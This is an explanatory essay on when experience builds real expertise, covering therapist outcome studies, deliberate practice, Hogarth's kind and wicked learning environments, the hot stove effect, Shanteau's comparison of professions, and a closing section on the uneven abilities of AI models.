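Research on doctors' years in practice and quality of care, which Choudhry and colleagues systematically reviewed in 2005, tends to find that longer practice goes with worse care. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* lists findings that older doctors know less, follow treatment standards less closely and have higher patient death rates. One explanation is that their knowledge goes out of date. In *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, doctors under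 35 scored better than older ones on primary care for mothers and children. Everyday practice may do little to correct this, because a patient's recovery on the old treatment doesn't show whether a newer one would have worked better.

Older doctors went to medical school in a different era, so comparing doctors of different ages at one time cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of when they trained. This makes the comparison weak evidence that individual doctors got worse. Following the same doctors over time avoids this problem.

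In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Simon Goldberg and colleagues analysed 6,591 patients of 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre, with an average of almost five years of records per therapist. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily life before every session, and the therapists could see the scores. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But this figure fell by 0.012 with each extra year of a therapist's experience, or about one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, and the therapists' age and earlier experience. Slightly fewer patients dropped out within the first two sessions as therapists gained experience.

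About 39% of the therapists had an upward trend, but many of these trends were based on few patients. The researchers contrast their result with a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they had developed over their careers. The surveyed therapists worked in more varied settings, so both findings may be right, but therapists could also easily feel that they had improved when they had not.

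*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with other data. It found largely no association between therapists' experience and outcomes, according to the entry in FORRT's replication record *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* That supports the absence of improvement better than it supports the tiny decline. A *Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) fixed a sentence that had reversed the codes for early dropout, a different measure from the symptom scores.

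The therapists got scores as quickly and as often as a forecaster gets results, but the causes of those scores were much less clear. A patient may feel better because of something the therapist did or because exams are over, whereas a forecaster has no effect on the rain. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* describes a second agency, which routinely reviewed clients' results in supervision and put much more effort into training. Therapists there tended to improve, but the agencies differed in other ways too, so this only suggests that process feedback helps. Therapists at the counselling centre may also have had little to learn from outcomes, since differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved.

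### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that skill depends on deliberate practice, which he and two colleagues defined in 1993 as structured activity designed specifically to improve performance. They asked violinists to estimate how much of it they had done. By age 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, a good but less accomplished group about 7,800, and the least accomplished group about 4,600. This finding inspired the popular "10,000-hour rule", but a later study of chess masters found totals ranging from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

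In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Practice explained 12% of the variance in performance overall, where variance explained is the square of the correlation between the two. It explained 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These original figures predate a 2018 correction. The result for professions is very uncertain because it comes from only seven correlations and 321 people.

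Macnamara and colleagues had also predicted that practice would matter more in predictable activities, and it did. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This result fits the claim that skill needs a regular environment but does not test it, because they rated predictability by how far the situation can change while a person is acting and how many actions are possible. An aviation emergency changes quickly, yet its warning signs may be very reliable.

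Ericsson objected to this kind of pooling. In *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice Versus Identifying Optimal Practice* (2016), a reply to a later meta-analysis, he pointed out that his musicians had practised tasks chosen by a teacher, with a clear goal and immediate, informative feedback. The total hours spent on looser practice are weak evidence of what that training does. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since anyone can explain a disappointing result by saying that the practice wasn't deliberate enough. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether the view is viable as a testable theory.

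Other researchers reanalysed the 2014 data and concluded that deliberate practice is a powerful and reliable way to improve. Hambrick and Macnamara replied in *More confusion about deliberate practice* that they had never called it unimportant, only less important than Ericsson claimed. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because practice could improve everyone a great deal and still explain little of the difference between people, especially in a profession where everybody has practised for years.

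The correlations are also poor evidence that practice causes skill. People who do well at something tend to keep practising it, and those who do badly tend to give up, so talent could produce much of the association. Errors in recall may also inflate it. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, but only 5% in studies that logged practice as it happened.

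### Whether anything can replace feedback on the job

Some therapists had feedback and didn't improve, so practice with feedback is not always sufficient for skill. To test whether feedback is necessary, one would instead have to look for people who became skilled without it.

Skill requires regularity, because otherwise there is nothing to learn, but it may not require personal feedback. If someone had told Hogarth's players to multiply *W* by 20 and subtract 1,020, they would have been nearly perfect from the first turn without feedback. Instruction can replace feedback if someone already knows the regularity and can state it. In that case, a formula could often make the judgment as well.

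Larrick and Feiler point out that people learn collectively. In their example, each of us can avoid poisonous mushrooms because others ate them and fell ill. Medical students likewise start from thousands of past studies. So feedback seems to be necessary for the group, but not for every member of it. When the group gets no proper feedback, teaching passes on its mistakes, as it did when doctors taught bloodletting for centuries. Theory can pass on mistakes too. Before the financial crisis, banks and investors relied on an elegant formula to estimate how far different investments would fail together, but it neglected how mortgage failures could spread once house prices fell.

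Instruction also works better for some learners than for others. In a study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe, junior doctors diagnosed more accurately if they read a list of the visible signs before looking at a photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph in their usual way. The list directed beginners to signs they might have missed, but it seems to have disrupted the routine that experienced doctors had developed by looking. In psychotherapy, instruction may not help much at any stage. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) write in *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy* that studies have not shown that therapists improve with specialised training.

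Simulation gives trainees practice with better feedback than the real task provides. A flight simulator lets a trainee pilot face a rare event such as an engine failure many times in a week and see the result at once. The pilot survives every mistake, which makes an extremely exacting environment lenient, and an instructor can stop the simulation to explain what went wrong. But a simulator contains only the regularities that its designers knew about and built in, so someone still has to check it against real flights. Otherwise, pilots may learn skills that don't transfer to real aircraft.

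## Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed the disease changed the appearance of the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his predictions. He was always right because he was carrying the infection from one mouth to the next on his fingers. The medical writer Lewis Thomas, who told the story in a 1983 memoir, called him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary. Her real name was Mary Mallon, and she was an Irish cook who spread typhoid among wealthy New York families without showing symptoms herself (*The Strange Case of Typhoid Mary*, Quanta Magazine, 2016).

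Thomas was writing decades after the events, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. The physician's feedback was good in most respects. Typhoid usually appears within about three weeks, he had many patients, and the outcome was rarely in doubt. But each new case seemed to confirm his theory, even if the tongue had shown no sign of the disease. He could have tested the theory simply by inspecting some tongues without touching them.

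### From good feedback to matching settings

Robin Hogarth used this story in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* to introduce wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links outcomes to the judgments or actions that led to them. Hogarth added in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (2002) that people in wicked environments can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay in the business publication Commoncog, quotes two examples from the book. The professional tennis player learns in a kind environment and the emergency room physician in a wicked one.

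This definition concerns only the quality of the feedback, so it doesn't cover someone who learned from excellent feedback but now faces different cases. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives a sharper definition that covers this situation. It distinguishes the learning setting, where a person learns how things are related, from the target setting, where they use that knowledge to predict or choose. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked if it doesn't. Textbook statistics avoids a mismatch by assuming a random sample from the population of interest, but a person's experience is rarely a random sample.

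Their example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates. He has learned from past applicants how test scores relate to performance (the learning setting, L), and he now has to predict how new candidates will perform (the target setting, T). The settings can match or differ in six ways:

| Case | How L and T relate | What happens to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They are the same | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
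| B (kind) | They are the same apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | L is missing part of T | He never sees how people with scores below 10 perform, because he doesn't hire them |
| D (wicked) | T is only a part of L | The local university has lowered its admission standards, so nobody with a high score applies any more, and he hasn't noticed |
| E (wicked) | L and T overlap only in part | The people he hires get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance |
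| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | He judges candidates by their looks, which have no bearing on performance |

The missing data in case C can make a good predictor look poor. Suppose scores correlate 0.5 with performance among all applicants, both follow a bell curve, and the manager hires the top 10% of scorers. Among the people he hires, the correlation will be only about 0.23, because their scores are too similar to explain much of the difference in their performance. If he looks only at his own staff, he may drop a test that sorts applicants well. Daniel Kahneman's army unit got reports only on candidates who had reached the officer school. If the unit's ratings influenced who went, the school's reports made those ratings look somewhat worse than they were.

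The change in the applicant pool in case D is the mildest problem, at least if the manager goes by the scores. He has seen plenty of middling candidates before, so he can still predict how each one will perform. He goes wrong if he relies on an overall impression, such as a belief that graduates of the local university usually turn out well. The two definitions also classify this case differently. His environment would be kind under the 2001 definition, because he had accurate and plentiful feedback on everyone he hired.

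Hogarth and colleagues list several familiar errors that people make when they learn from incomplete information. Failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so people overestimate the chance that a new business will succeed. Fund companies close their worst funds, so the average past return of the remaining ones is misleadingly high. Managers notice when an employee falls short of a target, but seldom find out how much more a successful employee could have done. In each case the person may reason well from what he has seen.

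People seldom correct for such gaps. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors to an unspoken assumption that the two settings match. The assumption takes no effort and is often good enough for a rough answer. Even people who know that cases are missing may not know how to correct for them. For example, a manager who realises that he has no data on rejected applicants still doesn't know how they would have performed.

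### Feedback that a decision creates

The gaps matter most when the judge's own decisions produce them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 600 of the applicants would succeed if hired. The manager chooses 100 on a worthless hunch, so he does no better than chance. About 60 of his choices would succeed without help. He gives all of them a mentor, which helps another 20 succeed, for a total of 80.

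| | Would succeed without a mentor | Would fail without a mentor | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hired | 60 | 40, of whom mentors rescue 20 | 80 successes, 20 failures |
| 900 rejected | 540 | 360 | Nothing |

The manager sees that 80% of his hires succeed and thinks he is a good judge of people. Of his 80 successes, 60 come from the high quality of the applicants, 20 from the mentors and none from his hunch. Hiring the applicants he liked least would have produced the same 80 successes. He never learns that 540 of the people he rejected would also have succeeded.

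More experience makes him surer without making him any more accurate. If *p* is the success rate in the learning setting, *n* is the number of cases and *b* is the systematic gap between the two settings, the expected squared error of the observed success rate is

*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The second term is random error, which shrinks as cases accumulate, while the first doesn't depend on *n*. Here *p* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the difference between the 80% he sees and the 60% of ordinary applicants who would succeed without help. With 100 hires, *b*² is 0.04 and the random term is 0.0016, so almost all of the error is already systematic. After ten such years he will be confident that the success rate is within a point or two of 80%.

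If he had hired people at random and given them no mentors, *b* would be zero. He would see a rate of about 60%, usually within five points of that in the first year and within two points after ten. This is why Hogarth and colleagues classify an environment with random error as kind. A person can learn from a large sample how strong a relation is, even a weak one, though luck still affects the next case.

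The manager can test his hunch by hiring some applicants at random, but only if he also gives them mentors. Without mentors, about 60% of the random group would succeed, and he would wrongly conclude that his hunch adds 20 points to the success rate. With mentors, about 80% of each group would succeed, although with 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of five or six points. In this example, the random hires are as good as the people he would have picked, so he loses nothing by running the test. But he doesn't know that beforehand, and if he trusts his hunch, he will expect the random hires to do worse.

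Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth analysed this kind of learning in 1978, in a paper on why the illusion of validity persists. As Hogarth summarises it, they showed that many things, including the judge's own actions, can distort feedback even in fairly simple tasks. Choosing one action can prevent a person from learning what would have followed from the others, and the feedback that does arrive may only strengthen a false belief. In Hogarth's everyday example, you smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you feel that the person likes you. If you hadn't smiled, the acquaintance might not have smiled either, and you would have inferred that they liked you less.

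Selection can also change the people who are rejected. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* makes this argument about sport, where selected athletes get coaching, funding and chances to compete, while those left out often lose the conditions they would need to produce comparable evidence. A selector who later checks on the rejected athletes may find that they are worse, partly because he rejected them. The hiring manager could at least learn something by following rejected applicants who found similar jobs elsewhere.

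### The hot stove effect

The hiring manager thinks too well of his own choices, but experience can also leave people with too low an opinion of something they tried and gave up. Someone who underrates an option stops choosing it and so never discovers the mistake, as they would if they had overrated it and kept choosing it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and from then on would not sit even on a cold one.

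The person need not avoid the option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires a few from university B when it can't fill its places. To apply his calculation to such a firm, suppose that graduates of B are exactly average, and that the firm scores each one by how far above or below average he or she turns out to be. It hires two. If their average score is positive, it hires ten more, and if it is negative, it hires only one more. The firm then averages all the scores.

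If the first two graduates average +1, the next ten will average about 0, so the overall average will be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single extra graduate will also score about 0, so the overall average will be about −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later scores dilute good starts much more than bad ones. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of such firms form too low an opinion of the university.

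Nobody in this example miscalculates or judges a graduate unfairly. Hiring fewer people from a university that looks worse is sensible, because continuing to hire from a poor one would bring in weaker employees. Denrell proves that the bias occurs whatever the distribution of results, as long as a better start always leads to a larger sample. Conversely, a hospital that examines more of a surgeon's cases after a bad start than after a good one will, on average, rate its surgeons too highly.

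More careful learners do only somewhat better. Denrell considers people who start with a correct idea of how options vary and who adjust their beliefs less when they have seen less. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority has a much higher opinion of it. The bias fades as the sample grows, but the sample grows slowly for a firm that has almost stopped hiring from university B.

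The bias grows in proportion to the spread of results. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the average error in the example grows from −0.14 to −0.71. This explains why, as Denrell and March argue, learning from experience works against risky or new options, even if nobody dislikes risk itself. They found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, but such learners also stay longer with options that really are poor.

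Evidence from outside the theory is consistent with the mechanism but does not rule out other explanations. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that chief executives and finance chiefs who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. They may have stopped taking risks that would have paid off, but they may also have learned a correct lesson about debt, or cautious firms may have preferred to hire them. The page also cites research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly distrusts strangers avoids dealing with them, and so never sees them behave honestly.

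### What "kind" does not mean

A kind environment can be difficult. Chess and professional tennis are both extremely hard, even though chess players can see the whole board. Judgment can also feel easy in a wicked environment, as diagnosis must have felt to the typhoid physician.

Kind environments need not be predictable either. Suppose one manager has a representative record of all past applicants, and their test scores correlate 0.2 with performance. This manager learned in a kind environment, but the test explains only 4% of the variation in performance. Another manager learned in a wicked environment, because he has records only for applicants who scored above 10. If his test correlates 0.8 with performance in that range, it explains 64% of the variation among the candidates he is likely to hire. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be worse in a noisy kind environment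 than in a wicked one. An environment that changes can also be kind if people can learn the pattern of change from experience, as they can with the seasons.

Commoncog distinguishes wicked environments from ill-structured domains. A domain is ill-structured if the same concept looks very different from one case to the next, as heart attacks and competitive advantages do. The method for solving a quadratic equation, by contrast, is always the same. A student whose teacher never marks any homework learns well-structured mathematics in a wicked environment, while a doctor who regularly finds out what happened to her patients learns ill-structured medicine in a much kinder one. Commoncog concludes that people can make their environments kinder with effort, for example by writing down each decision and their reasons at the time for later review. This can help people learn, but a diary of share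 purchases only gives an investor an honest record. It can't restore a publicly known price pattern that other traders have removed.

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used "wicked" in a different sense in 1973. Their "wicked problems" are public policy questions, such as how to reduce crime or poverty, where people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. No test settles whether a solution worked, and each attempt changes the situation for the next one. Typhoid is not a wicked problem in this sense, since everyone agrees what the disease is and a laboratory can identify it. Wicked problems do tend to occur in wicked learning environments, because a planner with no agreed test of success will struggle to learn from the results. But a hospital could have made the physician's environment kind by having him wash his hands, and poverty has no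 such simple remedy.

Kindness and regularity are also separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | Kind | Wicked |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Treating emergency patients and rarely learning how they fared later |
| **Irregular** | Betting on roulette with a full record of every spin | Hiring on a worthless hunch and mentoring the people hired |

Rain forecasters can become skilled. Emergency doctors see real signs of illness, so a hospital could help them use those signs better by sending them their patients' later results. Better feedback wouldn't make the manager's hunch work, but it would show that the hunch is useless. The roulette player already gets complete feedback, and the right lesson is that past spins contain no pattern, but many players don't learn it. Hogarth and colleagues would attribute this mistake to the player, because in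 a kind environment any error must come from the person and not from the experience.

### Building a kind environment on purpose

If kind environments teach the right lessons, researchers should be able to improve people's judgment by building one. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tried this with probability problems, which people often get wrong when they read them as text. They asked when people judge probabilities more accurately from experience than from a description.

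A standard problem of this type shows how the method works. One person in 100 has a disease. A test is positive for 80% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. Of 1,000 people, ten are ill and eight of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of being ill, or about 7%, though many people answer about 80%.

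In a simulation, a person can judge this from experience instead of calculating it. A computer draws one imaginary patient at a time with these probabilities. The person sees the positive results, mostly in healthy people, and judges how often patients who test positive are ill. This is a deliberately constructed version of case B in the job-selection table. The computer samples at random from the same process the question is about, so the two settings differ only by chance, and more draws reduce the difference.

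Soyer's working paper *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, participants with varying knowledge of statistics answered seven well-known probability problems, both with and without simulated experience. In the second, participants had to interpret the results of a regression analysis to make investment decisions. In both, even people with no grounding in statistics made accurate judgments after watching the simulated outcomes, and many preferred this format. Soyer's explanation is that people are remarkably good at registering how often things happen when they meet them one at a time. According to Hogarth and colleagues, participants in the simulation studies were also confident in their answers, and in this case the confidence was justified.

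Lejarraga and Hertwig systematically reviewed the experimental methods and found that the heuristics and biases programme had largely removed learning from judgment tasks. They think this may explain why its researchers drew much gloomier conclusions about people's statistical intuition than others had. Someone who fails a written puzzle may still judge frequencies well after seeing enough cases.

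But these simulations, like flight simulators, contain only what their designers already knew, so they mainly pass on known answers. A simulation could show the hiring manager why his 80% is misleading only if an outsider supplied the true success rate of rejected applicants. The simulations' success strongly supports the idea that people learn well from a matching sample, but it is weak evidence that ordinary workplaces can supply one.

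Hogarth and colleagues add that a wicked environment is sometimes useful. For example, a doctor who gives a placebo wants the patient to draw the wrong conclusion from feeling better.

### How wicked is an environment?

The 2015 framework by Hogarth and colleagues aims to classify environments and doesn't measure how kind they are. They say that kindness varies in degree, but they rank only a few types. They consider perfect prediction (A) kinder than prediction with random error (B), and B kinder than special treatment (E) or an irrelevant cue (F). This ranking mixes two criteria. A is above B because it has less noise, while B is above E because its errors aren't systematic. Their claim that kind environments are necessary for accurate inference is also too strong. If performance rises steadily with test scores, a manager who has seen only high scorers may predict the performance of low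 scorers quite well.

The irrelevant cue in Case F fits the framework poorly. If looks have nothing to do with performance, a manager who compares the two across a fair sample of employees will correctly find no relation. His learning setting matches his target setting, but there is no regularity to learn. The environment becomes wicked only if something hides the lack of a relation, for example if he hires only attractive people and mentors them. Case F therefore belongs with the roulette wheel unless one of the other mismatches is also present.

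Whether an environment is kind or wicked also depends on how one describes the target. If the manager wants to know how people he picks and mentors will do, his past success rate of 80% is an excellent guide. It is misleading only if he wants to know whether his hunch separates good applicants from bad ones. Similarly, the physician was right to expect typhoid in patients whose tongues he had touched. Hogarth and colleagues say that the judge must have a specific group of cases in mind, but two people can still classify the same job differently because they have different questions in mind.

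Without a measure, it is easy to call an environment wicked only after its experts have failed, which explains nothing. The environment has to be classified before their results are considered. A list of questions in Hogarth's *Educating Intuition*, which Commoncog reproduces, can help. The questions cover how often someone has made this kind of judgment, whether the feedback was clear and prompt, whether the person's own actions could have affected the result, and how much luck was involved. Anyone can answer them before looking at a track record, but Hogarth doesn't score the answers, so they don't show whether one environment is worse than another.

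Missing outcomes are the easiest part to measure. If a manager hires 900 of 1,000 applicants, doesn't mentor them, and sees 540 succeed, then between 540 and 640 of the 1,000 were good enough, depending on how the 100 rejected applicants would have done. If another manager hires only 100 and sees 60 succeed, the number could be anywhere from 60 to 960. Both belong to case C, but the second knows far less, because the width of the range equals the number of people rejected. Special treatment and unnoticed changes can't be measured this simply, because their size depends on what would have happened without the treatment or on what the new cases are like. Measuring them requires outcomes from the target setting itself, for example from hiring a random group of applicants and not mentoring them. Those outcomes can then be used to check the manager's judgment directly.

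## Why the task is rated and not the profession

Hogarth's questions about a learning environment concern one kind of judgment at a time, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job. People more often trust or distrust a whole profession. In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed earlier research to compare professions. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

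Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
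| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| The problem breaks down into parts | It doesn't |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Kahneman and Klein later settled on predictability, repetition and feedback as the conditions for skilled judgment. The first row adds another condition, which is whether the thing being judged stays the same. A soil sample stays the same while the judge examines it, but a patient changes during therapy, partly because of the therapist.

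### How far to trust the lists

Shanteau's comparison summarises a lot of research, but it is weak evidence about which features matter. He looked for the features after sorting the professions, and most of the features occur together. Some may also result from expertise, since people who understand their subject well are more likely to agree about it and to develop decision aids.

The two lists also came from different kinds of research. Shanteau pointed out that decision researchers had mainly studied experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had mainly studied experts in static fields such as physics. He thought this explained why the two literatures reached opposite conclusions about experts. But the researchers had also used different tests. Clinical psychologists were compared with formulas. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge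 engineering* (Bolger, 1995) describes a study in which expert physicists sorted physics problems by their principles, while novices sorted them by their wording. This shows that physicists think differently from beginners, which is a much easier test to pass than doing as well as a formula.

The evidence for some placements is much stronger than for others. It is strong for clinical psychologists, where Bolger cites a 1989 review of more than 50 comparisons between psychologists and novices. Training improved accuracy, but experience made almost no difference, and graduate students did as well as people who had practised for years. For court judges, Bolger cites a 1975 study in which they used only a few of the available facts when deciding sentences. That doesn't show that they sentenced badly, because a sentence has no agreed correct answer and a few facts may be enough.

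Some evidence also points the other way. Expert soil judges, who are on the good list, relied partly on materials irrelevant to the classification they were making, although objective soil analysis could easily have corrected them. Bolger suggests that the judges may have considered these materials out of habit, because they matter in other common tasks. Insurance analysts are on the good list too, but Bolger and his colleagues found that life insurance underwriters reviewed no claims made more than five years after the customer took out the policy. Most claims come later, so the underwriters learned little about whether they had judged their customers' health correctly.

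Experts may also do poorly because the test was flawed. Bolger warns that many studies of experts used very small samples or set tasks outside the experts' real work. In a 1972 study by Staël von Holstein, for example, experts forecast share prices worse than someone who gave the same probabilities every time. Yates, McDaniel and Brown note that he asked for forecasts two weeks ahead, apparently a much shorter period than professional forecasters are used to.

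### Fractionated expertise

Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because they showed real skill in some of their tasks but not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they believe it is the rule in professional life.

Kahneman and Klein give the example of an auditor who is expert in "hard" data, such as the money that customers owe a firm, but who may do much less well with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. They got this from Shanteau in a personal communication, so it is an informed opinion, not a measurement. It is plausible because an auditor can find out whether customers paid but may never hear about a fraud they missed.

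The neonatal studies of nurses found useful signs of illness that the textbooks lacked. But Bolger lists a 1981 study of nurses by Shanteau and others among those in which professionals used too little or irrelevant information.

Researchers have tested physicians' performance more directly by measuring their calibration. A physician is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients to whom she gives a 70% chance of having a disease turn out to have it. Bolger cites studies from the 1980s in which physicians' probabilities for pneumonia and for heart disease were worse calibrated than if they had given every patient the same probability. But he also cites a 1986 study in which physicians were very well calibrated about heart disease. Even "diagnosing heart disease" may therefore be too broad a category, perhaps because the doctors in the heart disease studies saw different patients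 or relied on different tests.

One consultation can also involve several skills. Eddy's 1982 review found that physicians who used X-rays to diagnose breast cancer misunderstood how the overall chance of cancer relates to the chance of a positive result in a woman who has it. A doctor could therefore read an X-ray correctly and then give the patient a badly wrong probability of cancer.

Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Hail is much rarer than rain and often falls on a small area, so forecasters have fewer cases to learn from and probably miss some of them. Similarly, financial analysts may be skilled at judging a firm's commercial prospects but not its share price.

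Experience of the same events doesn't guarantee the same skill. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study in which blackjack dealers were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, despite dealing thousands of hands a week. Expert bridge players, by contrast, were well calibrated when they predicted how many tricks they would win. Bridge players need that prediction to bid, whereas a dealer can do the job without knowing how common a hand is. Wright and colleagues report the explanation that dealers have no motive to pay attention to the feedback.

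Shanteau later put more weight on the task. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) argue that researchers should assess expert performance on the specific tasks of a field rather than by general characteristics that apply to every field.

### Why the boundary is hard to see

Kahneman and Klein had different examples of fractionated expertise in mind. Klein thought of experts who meet an unfamiliar situation in a familiar task, such as a physician whose patient doesn't fit any known illness. Good physicians often notice this because the symptoms break a pattern they know, and then search deliberately for the diagnosis.

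Kahneman had in mind professionals who use the same knowledge for a different purpose. An analyst who switches from judging a firm's profits to judging its share price still looks at the same company and accounts, so nothing seems unusual. Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts can be good at detecting anomalies in the outside world but are poor at telling where their own intuitions came from.

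Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, and much of it rightly makes them more confident. Feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous, so the confidence they gain from tasks they do well carries over to tasks they do badly.

Observers are in no better position, because they see the same job title and fluent manner in both tasks, and a qualification usually covers the whole profession. Bolger adds that salary, publications and media profile may be poor guides to actual ability. He also cites the argument that doctors who appear infallible find it easier to get patients to follow their advice. Confidence may therefore be part of the job, so a patient can't infer much from how sure the doctor sounds.

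### How finely to divide

If professions are too broad to rate, the obvious remedy is to rate smaller tasks, but each task has fewer cases. Suppose an auditor has made 400 judgments whose correctness is now known. She was right in 342 of 360 judgments about customers' debts (95%) and 24 of 40 about possible fraud (60%).

If *p* is the share of correct judgments and *n* is the number of cases, the margin of error is roughly 2√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). This is how it changes as the categories get smaller:

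| Category | Cases | Correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 400 | 92% | ±3 points |
| Customers' debts | 360 | 95% | ±2 points |
| All possible frauds | 40 | 60% | ±15 points |
| One of eight kinds of fraud | 5 | varies | about ±44 points |

Her overall figure of 92% is precise, but it is misleading for anyone who wants her opinion on a possible fraud. Her figure for fraud is 60%, compared with 95% for the other category. The margin of error for fraud is wide, but far too narrow to explain that gap.

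Eight kinds of fraud are too many to rate separately with only five cases of each. If her true success rate is 60% for every kind, there is about an even chance that she gets all five cases right in at least one kind, and about an even chance that she gets no more than one right in at least one kind. Her employer might then put her in charge of the first kind and take her off the second, even though she is equally good at both.

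Statisticians often compromise by partial pooling, which moves each small category's score towards the average. A simple way to do this is to add imaginary cases with average results to each category. With ten imaginary cases at 60%, a perfect score of 5 out of 5 becomes 11 out of 15, or 73%. Ten is about right if the categories' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. If they vary less than that, the employer should add more imaginary cases, because a surprising score is then more likely to be luck.

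Collecting more cases also helps, but slowly, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If the auditor sees ten possible frauds a year, she will need 16 years to collect 160, and her skill may well change in that time. Her employer could combine her cases with her colleagues', but that would show how well the firm's auditors judge fraud as a group, not how well she does.

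It therefore makes sense to divide tasks only where there is reason to expect different skill. Skill may differ when the conditions for learning do, for example when a task has different cues, the result takes longer to arrive, or the expert has rarely met the situation. The employer should also choose the categories before looking at the scores, because almost any record can be divided until one category shows an apparent strength.

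### Jagged AI

AI models also have uneven abilities, often called "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that seemed similar. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the experiment is evidence that AI abilities are uneven, but not of where their limits lie now.

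Gans's own contribution is a mathematical model. He imagines tasks arranged along a line, with points scattered at random where the AI knows the right answer. Between two such points, *a* and *b*, it has to estimate. If the right answers vary as a random walk along the line, the expected squared error at task *x* is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2.

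Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers spans above 6 metres unsafe would accept the bridge if given the 5-metre average, but should refuse it given the 6.8-metre one. The bridge becomes useful again if the user can see where the supports are, because she can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Similarly, an AI model that is too unreliable to trust everywhere can still be valuable to someone who knows which tasks it does well.

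Gans also argues that larger models don't remove the unevenness. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk would still be on the long ones. This depends on new knowledge being added at random. A developer who finds and works on the weak spots would make the spans more even, and Gans treats more regular coverage as a separate way to improve a model.

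A model's average score on a set of test questions, like a rating for a whole profession, can hide poor performance on the task someone needs done. Models can also be confidently wrong, as human experts can.

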